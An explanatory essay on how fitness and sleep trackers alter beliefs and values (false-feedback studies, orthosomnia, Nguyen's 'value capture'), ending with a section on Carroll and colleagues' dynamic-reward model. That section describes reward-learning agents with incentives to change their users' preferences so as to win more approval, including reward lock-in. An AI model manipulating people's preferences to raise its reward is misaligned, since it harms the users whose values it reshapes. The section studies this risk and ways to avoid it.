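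The lowered count affected belief as expected, but the raised count did no more than the accurate one. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that people read step counts in rough bands. Someone who walks 7,000 steps would see 4,200 with the lowered count, which looks low, and 9,800 with the raised count. Both 7,000 and 9,800 look respectable but fall short of the familiar 10,000. If this is right, a tracker's error matters most when it moves the count past a threshold the wearer already had in mind.

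The course consisted of three videos of three to five minutes, followed by short daily exercises. It taught that beliefs about one's activity can affect one's health, and encouraged people to count housework and other everyday effort as exercise. Their belief that they were active enough rose from 3.48 to 4.06, significantly more than with an accurate count alone. They also reported better everyday functioning, but did not walk more. Some of the improvement may be people repeating what the videos taught, since the questionnaire measured the belief the course promoted.

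### How much weight the results can bear

Zahrt and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They did not correct for multiple tests, and they ask readers to look for consistent patterns more than for individual significant results. Besides the belief, they measured 17 outcomes. If the lowered count had no effect on any of them, about one of the 17 p-values should still fall below .05 by chance, and six did. That is some evidence of a real effect, though the outcomes overlap and all six comparisons rely on the same 41 people with accurate counts. A standard correction for 17 tests would lower the threshold to about .003, and none of the six would meet it.

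The physical results are the least convincing. Heart rate rose nearly as much in the group with raised counts, who had no reason to feel inactive. Average blood pressure fell in the accurate group and rose slightly in all three others, including the group that took the course, so the accurate group may have been unusual.

The measure of belief also has a problem, because the groups differed before anyone saw a count. People who would get lowered counts rated the adequacy of their activity at 3.73, and those who would get accurate counts rated it at 3.18. During the feedback the averages were 3.57 and 3.47, so people with lowered counts ended up with no worse an opinion of their activity than people with accurate ones. Some of the difference in the table could be chance high and low ratings moving back towards the average. The result for healthy produce has the same weakness, but the results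 for mental health and self-esteem do not, because there the two groups started close together and moved apart.

The researchers excluded 45 people from the analysis, mostly because they had not completed the study. Eleven of them had strongly suspected a manipulation, so the results describe people who trusted the watch. Earlier research on such beliefs is also mixed. In one well-known study, hotel room attendants who learned that their work counted as exercise had lower weight and blood pressure a month later, but Zahrt and colleagues also cite a similar study with healthy adolescents that found no effect on health.

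### What an agent counting steps would have missed

The people shown lowered counts averaged 7,025 steps a day before the feedback and 7,046 during it. An agent that could see only their steps would have found no change that needed explaining, although their self-esteem and mental health had worsened compared with those of people who saw accurate counts.

In the earlier model of Mara's walking, suppose a false count makes her worry about her health, and the worry lowers her utility by w however far she walks. She now chooses her number of steps, n, to maximise kn − n²/2 − w instead of kn − n²/2. The best n is still k, so she walks as far as before but is worse off. A company that tested two displays by their effect on step totals would judge the worrying one harmless.

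The average could also have stayed steady because people changed in opposite directions. Stanford University's registration predicted that a better opinion of one's activity would raise motivation and therefore activity, but this did not happen. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that thinking oneself active enough might strengthen some people's commitment and make others complacent. The data are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the lowered group runs from a loss of 546 steps a day to a gain of 545.

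A shopping assistant that watched what people ate could have made the opposite mistake. People shown lowered step counts reported eating more high-fat food and less produce, which the assistant would naturally take for a change of taste. A belief could explain it just as well, because someone who thinks her health is already suffering may see less point in eating salad. We can't tell from the trial which it was, because Zahrt and colleagues told everyone the truth only after the final measurements and report no later check on whether people went back to their old diets. They also report no measure of how much people enjoyed walking, so the trial neither supports nor undermines Etkin's finding that a count reduces enjoyment.

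### False sleep scores

Sleep suits this kind of experiment because people cannot observe themselves sleeping. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, attached 50 students to equipment that supposedly measured how much of the night they had spent in REM sleep. They told some students 28.7%, described as above average, and others 16.2%, described as below average and linked to poor test results. The students then heard a series of numbers, one every 1.6 seconds, and had to add each to the one before. Those told 28.7% got an average of 34.8 out of 50 right, compared with 22.1 for those told 16.2%. How well the students thought they had slept made no difference to their scores.

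In that experiment, the tester knew which figure each student had received. When Draganich and Erdal repeated it with 114 students and a tester who did not know, the scores were closer, at 32.2 and 26.2. The false figure also affected scores on a test of verbal fluency, but not on tests of matching symbols to digits or remembering digits. Students who expected to do badly may have tried less hard, which would still be an effect of belief. If so, an observer who took effort as a sign of interest would have wrongly concluded that these students were less interested.

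*Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005) comes closer to separating belief from preference. On three consecutive mornings, 22 people with insomnia received a sleep score of either 1 (poor) or 4 (good) out of 5. Everyone got at least one of each, in an order unrelated to how they had slept. According to a motion sensor, they slept 7.2 hours on nights with a poor score and 7.3 on nights with a good one. After a poor score, people had more negative thoughts, felt sleepier and did more of what the researchers call safety behaviours, such as napping, cancelling social plans and exercising less.

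People's behaviour followed a score that could change from one morning to the next. A liking for company is unlikely to change that quickly, so a change in belief is a much better explanation than a change in preference. The evidence is limited because people reported their own behaviour, and the scale combined 17 items, so it is unclear which of them changed. Everyone received a score, so it is also unclear whether poor scores did harm or good ones helped.

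Other experiments conflict on whether the effect extends to performance. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia one false sleep reading from a watch. By evening, those given a bad reading felt less alert and more tired than those given a good one, but did about equally well on a vigilance test. In Rahman and colleagues' *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), 16 healthy people slept in a room where the clock sometimes ran fast or slow, and their reaction times followed how long they thought they had slept. This second result is only tentative evidence because the study had so few people and no analysis planned in advance.

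In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) emailed healthy sleepers a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from a week of sleep diaries. Among the 46 people they analysed, the score made no difference to worry at bedtime or to sleep over the following week. Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may have some protection against a single bad score. Their data cast doubt on this, because the participants averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire of sleep problems, close to the 9.6 of Semler and Harvey's insomnia patients. It seems likelier that participants didn't believe an emailed score with no sensor behind it, or that one score was too few to have an effect.

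### Patients preoccupied with a sleep score

Clinicians have described people who worry about their sleep scores for much longer than a few days. The psychologist Kelly Glazer Baron and her colleagues named this orthosomnia in a 2017 report on three patients, which Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* summarises. Mr. R, 39, concluded from his tracker that he was tired and irritable only when he slept less than eight hours, and he went to bed each night anxious to see eight hours in the morning. Ms. B, 27, complained that she slept poorly and woke unrefreshed, and her Fitbit also recorded poor sleep. All three patients spent more and more time in bed to raise their sleep totals, which sleep therapists advise against. But the third, a 69-year-old man, also benefited, because his tracker helped lead to a diagnosis of sleep apnoea.

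Three patients can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether trackers cause it. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 523 adults, mostly young women, and classified 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% of them as having orthosomnia, depending on how much anxiety about sleep the definition required. The definition also required owning a sleep tracker, so people with the same worries but no tracker were excluded. Tracker users were more anxious about their sleep than other people, but this may be because anxious sleepers are more likely to buy trackers.

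*Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) found that preoccupation with sleep is partly separate from using a device to track it. In a survey of 994 people, those whose concern about sleep interfered with their lives also tended to have rigid sleep habits (a correlation of 0.60), but each was only modestly correlated with tracking sleep on a device (0.33 and 0.36). In a second sample, people who scored higher for orthosomnia also tended to be perfectionists and to worry about their health. *Orthosomnia* (Pham, 2026) likewise suggests that orthosomnia may reflect a broader pattern of perfectionism and excessive effort to sleep. On this view, people who worry about their tracker's numbers were often already inclined to worry before they used one.

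### When a belief becomes a goal

Mr. R began with a belief about himself, that he felt bad after less than eight hours of sleep, and ended with a goal of sleeping eight hours every night. Whether his preferences changed depends on what he would do if he learned that seven hours left him just as alert. If he would drop the goal, he had only ever wanted eight hours as a means to feeling well. If he would still want his tracker to show eight hours, he has acquired a new preference. Rush University's account of his case is consistent with both possibilities.

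Correcting a person's belief may show whether their preferences have changed, but only if they accept the correction. When a sleep laboratory recorded plenty of deep sleep during Ms. B's night there, she asked why her Fitbit showed otherwise. Her continued worry is not evidence that she had come to value good scores for their own sake, because she still believed that she slept badly. Other people do accept a correction. The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes a study in which people with insomnia became less anxious about sleep after a motion sensor showed them that they fell asleep sooner than they thought.

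The results of taking the device away are harder to interpret. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Why We Don’t Recommend Wearable Sleep Trackers* describes a client who replaced her tracker with a paper log during treatment for insomnia. Her anxiety fell at once, and she began to sleep better. She may have stopped caring about the score, or she may have cared as much as before and felt better because she didn't see it. The treatment may also have helped.

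Beliefs about one's own tastes are even harder to distinguish from preferences. If Mara's app congratulates her every week on her love of walking, she may start to say that she loves it, and her questionnaire answers will change whether or not she enjoys her walks more. She may also walk more to live up to the description, and come to enjoy it.

A false belief can lead to a real change of preference. Suppose Mara goes to the exercise class because her faulty tracker says she is unfit, then makes friends there and comes to look forward to it. At first the class is worth 6 to her if she is unfit and 2 if she is fit. After ten weeks, those values have risen to 8 and 4. She would stop going if she discovered the fault in the first week, but would carry on if she discovered it in the tenth, even though she would never have started without the fault. An agent that corrected her in the tenth week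 and saw her carry on would be right that she now likes the class, but wrong to infer that she had liked it when she signed up.

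## Value capture: when a step count replaces the goal it served

Mara began walking home to clear her head. Suppose that a year later she walks home to reach 9,000 steps, takes the long way even when she is exhausted, and has given up swimming because it adds nothing to the count. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls this kind of change value capture. He opens with the story of John and Shelley, who refused to go to the opera on a long European holiday because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always visible, and they had no similar number for the opera or for time with a friend.

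### The three conditions

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed, or is still developing such values.
2. She is in a larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That explicit version, unmodified, comes to dominate her practical reasoning in the relevant part of her life.

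Under the third condition, the external version has to dominate, meaning that it becomes Mara's main source of reasons for acting in that area. Merely liking to see a high count does not qualify. She also has to leave the external version unchanged. If she got the idea of a daily walk from her mother and over the years turned it into a slow circuit of the park with a stop to watch the ducks, she adapted the value, so this is not value capture. The definition covers people who were brainwashed into a value as well as those who adopted it gladly. It also covers groups. Nguyen's example is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report on its limits, but governments largely ignored the report and worked on improving their rank.

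Nguyen's 2020 book on games included a further step, "Our lives get worse" (quoted in White 2024, *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*). Nguyen's 2024 definition omits it. This is an improvement, because we can now ask whether a captured person is worse off without the answer being true by definition.

A metric can replace a value that someone has already worked out, or it can serve as a shortcut for someone who is still working out what they care about. Mara's case would be a replacement if she had known for years what she liked about walking. A teenager would be taking the shortcut if he got a tracker before he had any idea what exercise could do for him and decided that fitness means 10,000 steps. Comparing his values before and after would reveal little, because no earlier value has disappeared.

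Nguyen also distinguishes two depths of capture. In wholesale capture, a person's stated values change, as when someone who entered a career for joy now says it is about the money. In application capture, a person still says she holds the old value but judges success by the metric. His example is an academic who says he cares about truth and understanding but judges articles by their citations, and then writes more articles like the ones that were cited often.

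A value normally involves both caring about something and judging by it, but application capture separates the two. An academic may sincerely care about understanding but judge work by its citation count, and a questionnaire about his values would not detect the capture.

### Controlled proxies and information

In much ordinary use of a tracker, a person treats the metric as a rule of thumb and still checks it against her fuller values. The metric is then a controlled proxy, and this is not value capture. Nguyen, for example, describes wanting to be healthy in a sense he finds hard to express: feeling good in his body, moving comfortably, and losing the clumsiness that comes from too many hours at a laptop. Nobody can consider all of that when deciding whether to take the stairs, so he might aim at a step count instead. After a few months he would ask whether he was happier and his body was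 working better, and keep, change or drop the target accordingly.

A person can also treat a metric as information. Nguyen imagines a student who wants to work on immigration reform and knows that a highly ranked law school would give her influence. She considers the rankings, but she would accept a lower-ranked school that trained her for the work she wants to do.

Applied to Mara, the differences look like this:

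| Use of the count | What she says she wants | How she judges the past few months | What she does when her knee hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | To feel well | By how she feels, with the count as one fact among several | Rests |
| Controlled proxy | To feel well | By how she feels, though she aims at the count from day to day | Rests, and lowers or drops the target |
| Application capture | To feel well | By the count | Keeps walking |
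| Wholesale capture | A high count | By the count | Keeps walking |

As long as her knee is fine, her step record could be identical in all four rows. Only a conflict between the count and her health would show whether the count is still a proxy for her health or has replaced it as her goal, and a healthy person may go years without such a conflict.

The boundary is also less sharp than it looks in the table, because Nguyen does not say how often a person must check a proxy to keep it under control. How they check matters too. If Mara asks herself every January whether the tracker is doing her good, but answers by looking up her yearly total, she reflects regularly but is still captured. Nguyen suspects that many cases begin as harmless proxies. He has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal.

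### The tailoring argument

It is not obvious what is wrong with value capture when people choose it. Nguyen considers three possible harms: captured people may lose autonomy, explicit values may be too crude for what humans care about, or standardised values may fit particular people badly. He develops the third in an argument with three premises.

The first is that values serve us best when we adjust them based on our experience of living by them. Nguyen takes this from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people discover what to care about by a kind of induction. They try out a goal, notice whether they feel engaged or bored and miserable, and revise it. Nguyen's own example is rock climbing. He started with the climbers' standard goal of moving up the difficulty scale and felt exhausted and full of dread. He then chose elegant climbs, trying to do them with as much control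 as possible, and came home restored.

The second premise is that Mara has necessary knowledge that the company that designed her tracker lacks. She can tell that she is bored on the ring road and happy by the canal, while the company has to choose something that works tolerably well for millions of people.

The third is that standardised metrics are hard to adjust, which is what makes them useful to institutions. Nguyen relies on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that strangers can share numbers easily because someone has removed whatever takes local knowledge to interpret. Medieval England measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the place could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up, but can't tell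 from the total how many families the land could feed. A step likewise counts the same on the ring road as by the canal.

If the premises are right, a person who adopts a standardised metric unmodified loses some of the fit between her values and her life. This holds even if she was well informed and willing, because the loss comes from the content of the value. Nguyen compares it to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where the user consents but has to accept all the terms together. He doesn't conclude that value capture is always wrong, since a shared, rigid target may be worth the loss when the goal is to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates. He finds it much harder to see what people gain by all pursuing the same definition of fitness.

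The third premise is less secure for trackers than for university rankings. Mara can't change how her device detects a step, but she can lower her target, hide the display or switch to active minutes, and no admissions office needs her total to be comparable with anyone else's. She can therefore change how much she aims for and, to some extent, what she aims for, but only among the things a wrist sensor can record. Ohnesorge, in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that philosophers who want measures to match stakeholders' values have not shown that successful measurement leaves that much room for choice. If he is right, some of the rigidity comes from measurement itself and would remain even if no institution had an interest in it.

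The first premise is an empirical claim with little evidence behind it. Nguyen's climbing story is persuasive, but it covers only one person and one hobby. He does not cite any comparison of people who adjusted their goals with people who kept the standard ones.

### Nguyen's doubt about autonomy

Nguyen no longer argues that value capture is bad mainly because it reduces self-government, though many readers will feel that it is. In the preprint of his article, he described deliberating about one's values as a central part of autonomy, which people outsource when a metric captures them. In the published version, he writes that autonomy is the option he is "most undecided about". An earlier draft had rested the whole case on autonomy, but he concluded that the argument could not survive the literature on relational autonomy, especially feminist critiques of the idealised independent self.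 Even very autonomous people get many of their values from parents, friends and communities. A theory that objected to the Fitbit for supplying a value from outside would have to object to these influences too, while one that required only consent would not rule out the Fitbit.

Nguyen has not entirely given up the appeal to autonomy. John Owens and Alan Cribb, who have also written about Fitbits, distinguish control over one's own deliberation from the power to carry out what one decides. They think trackers may help with the first but can't help with the second, because trackers do nothing to reduce social inequality. Nguyen replies in a footnote that trackers significantly undermine the first as well. This claim about autonomy is stronger than his main argument needs. The tailoring argument requires only that an ill-fitting value makes a person's life go worse, whether or not self-determination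 is the right standard for judging how they came to hold it.

### What *The Score* adds

In January 2026 Nguyen published a book on the subject, *The Score*. According to the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’* (2026), the book is about why scoring systems bring so much joy in games and drain the life out of official rankings. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, that he had long blamed the harm from institutional scores on how explicit they are, until he realised that the scores in games are just as explicit.

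He answers that players can change a game or leave it. They can invent house rules, play badly on purpose or put the box away, and nobody needs their points to be comparable with a stranger's. But an employee who ignores her performance targets may lose her job. Nguyen also distinguishes goals from purposes, which he learned to do from the philosopher Barbara Herman. When friends play cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun, so someone who loses but enjoys the evening has not wasted it. People often have to concentrate on a goal to achieve a purpose that they can't reach directly. Nguyen says that he can't clear his head by trying to, but he can do it by climbing.

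By this standard, a tracker that someone buys for herself is closer to a game than to a performance target, because she can take it off whenever she likes. An employer's tracker is different. In *Inadvertent User Outcomes of Wearable Health Technology*, Cafritz (2024) describes interviews at a financial company in the southern United States that gave employees free Fitbits as part of a wellness programme. The interviews suggested that the programme had reduced employees' job satisfaction and general well-being.

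Nguyen also views simple scores more favorably than he did in the article. Before he took up climbing, he thought of exercise as a way to burn calories. The difficulty scale led him to try harder routes, which forced him to pay attention to how he moved, and he discovered that movement could be beautiful. The scale helped him for about five years and began to spoil climbing only when he stopped improving. On his account, a beginner may need a crude goal to discover what is valuable in an activity, and the harm comes from keeping that goal too long. He thinks it is very good for some people to chase a running metric for a while, provided they later ask whether it is still the right target.

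The book widens the second condition a little. In an interview about it, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that a person may meet the simplified value "near a technology or an institution", which includes a privately bought wristband. He does not claim to be immune. 99% Invisible's *The Score* describes him catching himself wanting to reduce his son's screen time, although his own had once soared because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet. He doesn't offer much of a cure either. *Book Review* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as admitting "I don't have a great answer here" on whether people can stop playing somebody else's game.

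### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that people buy trackers to be motivated. *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an unsigned essay, develops this objection by arguing that Nguyen looks for reflection at the wrong moment. Its author walks more to increase a number on a screen, and regards this as harmless because the reflection happened before buying the Fitbit. Many people likewise decide once to eat the same breakfast every day, and nobody worries about their autonomy.

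This is a fair point about breakfast, but a buyer has not yet lived with the count. On the tailoring argument, people need that experience to adjust a value, so reflecting at the time of purchase is too early. Etkin's respondents wrongly expected a count to make walking more enjoyable, which shows that such early judgements can be badly wrong. The essay's author partly concedes this by requiring users to check from time to time whether their original reasons still hold. Someone who does so, and would act on the answer, is using what Nguyen calls a controlled proxy. The two sides still disagree about how many people check, and neither has figures.

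A related objection is that gamification helps people overcome weakness of will. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends it because it can turn monotonous tasks into fun, and Nguyen accepts that a person who finally does what she has long meant to do may have gained autonomy. He replies that there is a trade-off, and that people see what they gain more clearly than what they lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week of the exercise that suits Mara best is worth 10 to her, but she manages it only four weeks in ten, for an average of 4. A week of chasing steps is worth only 7, but she manages it eight weeks in ten, so she does better, with an average of 5.6. If her knees then begin to suffer and a week of steps is worth only 5, the average drops to 4 and the steps are no longer better. If she were using the count as a proxy, she would notice and reconsider, but if she were captured,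 she would see that she was still hitting her target eight weeks in ten.

All values have outside sources, and Nguyen agrees. A friend taught him to hear what was exciting in live jazz improvisation, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did. Parents, religions and friends supply a starting point that people then make their own. He objects to values that people keep exactly as they received them. This reply is good, but it applies to more than metrics. Someone who holds her parents' religion exactly as they taught it seems to meet the third condition, so whether the definition covers her depends on whether that religion counts as a simplified version of some richer value.

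White questions the evidence for value collapse, a companion idea of Nguyen's meant to explain why people whose values have been captured do not correct themselves. The idea is that values direct attention, so someone with a narrow, explicit value stops noticing the experiences that would show her what it leaves out. White says this claim is empirically underdetermined on its own, and he tries to support it with experiments on attention. In one, people learned to associate a colour with winning money, and afterwards the colour slowed them down in a visual search where it was irrelevant. White admits that the experiment may conflate value with reward and that it is remote from life online. It shows that a past reward can draw the eye, but not that someone who cares about steps will fail to notice her own boredom, which is hard to miss.

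### How good the evidence about trackers is

Nguyen writes that the existence of value capture is well documented, but the evidence is mostly about institutions. His main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of *US News and World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants weighed schools with different missions, and many thought hard about what they wanted from a legal career. In the online discussions they studied, the rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. Some applicants were responding only to employers who cared about rank, but a majority seemed to care about it directly.

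Even this case has another explanation. An applicant who believes that the ranking measures how good a school is will follow it without any change in what he values. If he would ignore the ranking on learning that it depends heavily on entrants' test scores and grades, he had acquired a false belief, like someone who trusts a faulty step counter. Online discussions would look similar whether applicants' values or only their beliefs had changed.

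Nguyen's evidence about trackers consists of the story of John and Shelley, which he heard from a disappointed travelling companion, and remarks from people he has met. The story fits value capture well, but doctor's orders or a lack of interest in opera could also explain what the couple did.

In *I track, therefore I walk*, Attig and Franke (2018) surveyed 210 tracker users to look for what they call a dependency effect, in which people become less motivated to be active when their tracker is unavailable. They concluded that the effect plays a role in everyday use. It was stronger among people who exercised and tracked for external reasons, who disliked uncertainty, or who had little hope of success, and weaker among people who were active because they enjoyed it.

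Cafritz repeated much of this survey with 212 students at Colby College in Maine, who had used trackers for an average of two and a half years. He asked them to imagine four situations, such as having to get to the fourth floor after leaving the tracker at home, and to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they were to be less active than usual. He also asked 13 other questions, including whether activity seemed more valuable when the tracker measured it and whether they felt successful only when the tracker confirmed that they had done enough. The average across both parts was 2.43, below the midpoint of 3.5, and 9% of the students scored above the midpoint. Students who exercised mainly for external reasons averaged 2.81, compared with 2.27 for those who exercised mainly because they enjoyed it.

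So most users say they would take the stairs anyway. About one in eleven leans toward saying they wouldn't, though the midpoint is an arbitrary cutoff and people may not know how they would behave. The link with external motivation is also hard to interpret. Cafritz asked students to recall why they had exercised before they owned a tracker, which for many was years earlier. Someone who now exercises for the count may remember having always been that way.

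A person can also depend on a tracker without value capture. In the model of Mara's walking, suppose that enjoyment contributes 5,000 of her daily steps, the displayed number 2,000 and expected benefits 2,000, for a total of 9,000. On a day without the tracker, she walks 7,000. She would walk that much less whether the number had replaced her idea of health or she had bought the tracker for motivation, reviewed it every few months and found that it was doing her good. The drop shows that the display affected her walking, but not whether she still controls that influence.

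The question about whether activity seems more valuable when the tracker records it is closer to Nguyen's idea. Cafritz gives only an average for all 13 questions (2.57), so we can't tell from his results how many students felt that an uncounted walk was wasted. Even that feeling is ambiguous evidence of value capture, because someone who keeps careful records for information is also annoyed by a gap in them.

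Cheating is stronger evidence that the count has replaced the goal. White cites research in which many users of exercise games found ways to raise their step counts without exercising. A person who shakes her phone to gain steps can't be using the count as a guide to her health. But if the app offers prizes or a place on a leaderboard, she may want those and not care about steps. In that case she is responding to an incentive, as the law schools did when a lower rank cost them donations.

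### Calorie counting and disordered eating

Value capture could do the most harm when the number concerns food. Nguyen mentions people who take up exercise for their health and come to care about their weight or body mass index. An app that sets a daily calorie limit turns eating well into a number, and its user may start to follow that number instead of her own hunger. Among Cafritz's students, 30.5% regularly tracked calories they had eaten or burned. Daily Maverick's *Five hidden pitfalls of fitness tracking* (2026) notes growing reports of anxiety, shame and disordered eating among users of fitness trackers.

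Reports like these don't show what causes what. Counting calories might make a person preoccupied with food, but someone who is already restricting what she eats also has an unusually strong reason to download a calorie counter. A survey that found more disordered eating among people who count calories would fit both explanations, as well as a third in which the app makes an existing worry worse. Randomly assigning people to count calories would help, but researchers would have good ethical reasons to exclude anyone with a history of eating disorders, and those people are the most likely to be harmed.

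Whether value capture is the right description also depends on what the user wanted before she started using the app. If a woman had a broad aim of eating well and the calorie limit replaced it, the three conditions fit. If she already wanted above all to weigh less, the app gave her a more exact tool for a goal that was already narrow. Removing the app might help her in both cases, but in the second it would not change her goal.

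### Users who ignore, reinterpret or abandon their numbers

However, many people seem not to take their numbers very seriously. Some treat them as a toy and soon tire of them, as many of Kerner and Goodyear's pupils did. Others reinterpret what they see, as Nguyen did when he noticed that the sharp rise in his screen time came mostly from reading Kant. Mounk describes a high-achieving student who realised that she had become good at satisfying metrics and was unhappy. She kept pursuing goals, but put a reminder on her phone's background to ask whether this was the game she wanted to be playing.

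Attig and Franke write in *Abandonment of personal quantification* that many people give up tracking after only a few months. This suggests that buying a tracker does not usually lead to lasting capture, but it does not show how many of those people ever used the count as a controlled proxy. Some may have decided that tracking was doing them no good, while others may have stopped for unrelated reasons, such as losing the charger.

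Abandonment also distorts surveys of current users, such as Cafritz's, because they omit people who found the numbers oppressive and stopped wearing the tracker. The remaining users include some whom the count still serves well and some who can no longer imagine a good day without it, and the company that makes the device would see both as loyal customers.

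## Agents rewarded by preferences they can influence

A wristband that shows a step count may change what its wearer cares about, but it shows the count whether or not she changes. A learning agent rewarded for its user's approval can get more reward by doing things she already approves of, or by changing her so that she approves of what it does. Carroll and colleagues built the dynamic-reward model to work out when changing her brings more reward.

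### The parts of the model

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward model replaces the single reward function with a family of them. It has five parts:

- S, the states of the outside world, such as the hour and the weather.
- Θ, the possible reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for a cognitive state the person could be in.
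- A, the agent's actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition rule. It gives the probability of each next state s′ and next parameter θ′ when the present ones are s and θ and the agent takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward functions. Each one scores a step from s to s′ as the person would score it in cognitive state θ.

The transition rule covers both s and θ, so the agent's actions can change how the person judges its later actions. Each reward function can score every step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Mara can object today to a coach nagging her next month, even if she would welcome it by then.

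Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as the output of the best available reward-learning method applied to her in her present state. That output can change even when nothing she cares about has changed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to compare pieces of behaviour by a chosen rule, such as the total reward in each piece or how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing their underlying reward function. If a learning method assumed one rule and the person switched to another, its output would change, and the dynamic-reward model would record a new θ.

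Carroll and colleagues argue that adding θ to the state of an ordinary decision model leaves open which reward function should score each step. They write an answer as U(ξ), a score for a whole trajectory ξ, which is the full sequence of states, cognitive states and actions. They prove that once someone has chosen U, an ordinary model can express the same problem by storing the history in the state and giving U as the reward at the end. The mathematics is then routine, but it doesn't determine which U to choose.

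### A coach that can set Mara a step target

Suppose Mara is always in one of two cognitive states, in which she values either varied exercise or her step count. Each day, a coach sets her a step target or leaves her alone. The table gives the reward for each action and its effect on her.

| | Set a target | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if she values varied exercise | −1 | 0 |
| Reward if she values her count | +3 | 0 |
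| What she values the next day | Her count | Varied exercise |

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The best policy never sets a target under the reward function Mara has when she values varied exercise, but always sets one under the reward function she has when she values her count. Carroll and colleagues call a model normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reachable reward function, meaning every one that some policy could bring about. Mara's model is ambiguous in this sense.

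Suppose she starts out valuing varied exercise, and the coach sets a target on each of H days. Real-time reward scores each day as she judges it on that day. The first target earns −1 and each later one earns 3, so the total is −1 + 3(H − 1). Initial reward scores every day as she would have judged it at the start, so the total is −H. Final reward scores every day as she judges it at the end, so the total is 3H. Over 30 days, the same targets are worth 86, −30 and 90, respectively.

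Leaving her alone earns 0 under all three objectives. An agent trained on initial reward leaves her alone, and one trained on final reward sets a target every day. An agent trained on real-time reward also sets a target every day if it plans at least two days ahead. If it plans only one day ahead, a target earns −1, so it leaves her alone.

To say that the coach influenced Mara, we need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the no-agent baseline, which is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states if the agent did nothing. Without the coach, Mara would value varied exercise every day. A policy influences her if it changes the baseline probabilities, and an objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every best policy influences her.

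An agent can have an influence incentive without aiming to change Mara's values. Suppose the coach's developer rewards it for advertisements viewed, and users with step targets open the app more often. The best policy then sets targets, which changes what Mara values, although her values add nothing to the coach's reward. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive. Under earlier definitions, which depended on whether an agent could gain by controlling a person's preferences, the change would be a side effect.

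"Doing nothing" also has to be defined. If it means that the coach goes silent but the wristband still shows Mara her steps, the display alone may lead her to care more about her step count. That change is then part of the baseline, and a coach that leaves it alone counts as having no influence. If the baseline is life without the wristband, the same coach shares responsibility for the change. Estimating what would have happened under the chosen baseline is a separate problem.

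### Lock-in

Scoring by initial reward protected Mara because she started out valuing varied exercise. Suppose instead that the company learns her reward function after a month in which she has become absorbed in her count. Left alone, she would go back to valuing varied exercise after one day. But by her initial reward, daily targets score 3H and leaving her alone scores 0, so the coach sets a target every day.

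Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Mara spent a holiday without her phone and came home wanting to swim, the coach would set a target the next morning despite her objection, because it still scores everything by the reward function it learned earlier. Relearning her preferences every month might not help either, since after daily targets she would say that she wants them. Whether using the initial reward protects Mara or holds her to preferences she no longer has depends on when the company asked for them.

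### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which are their own. The table applies them to Mara over two or more days.

| Objective | Reward function that scores each day | Best policy if she starts out valuing varied exercise | Best policy if she starts out valuing her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on that day | Always set targets | Always set targets |
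| Final reward | Hers at the end | Always set targets | Always set targets |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leave her alone | Always set targets |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had that day without the agent | Leave her alone | Set one target, then leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on that day, but the agent must not change how it develops | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
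| Myopic reward | Hers today, ignoring later days | Leave her alone | Always set targets |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer chooses | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable one | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |

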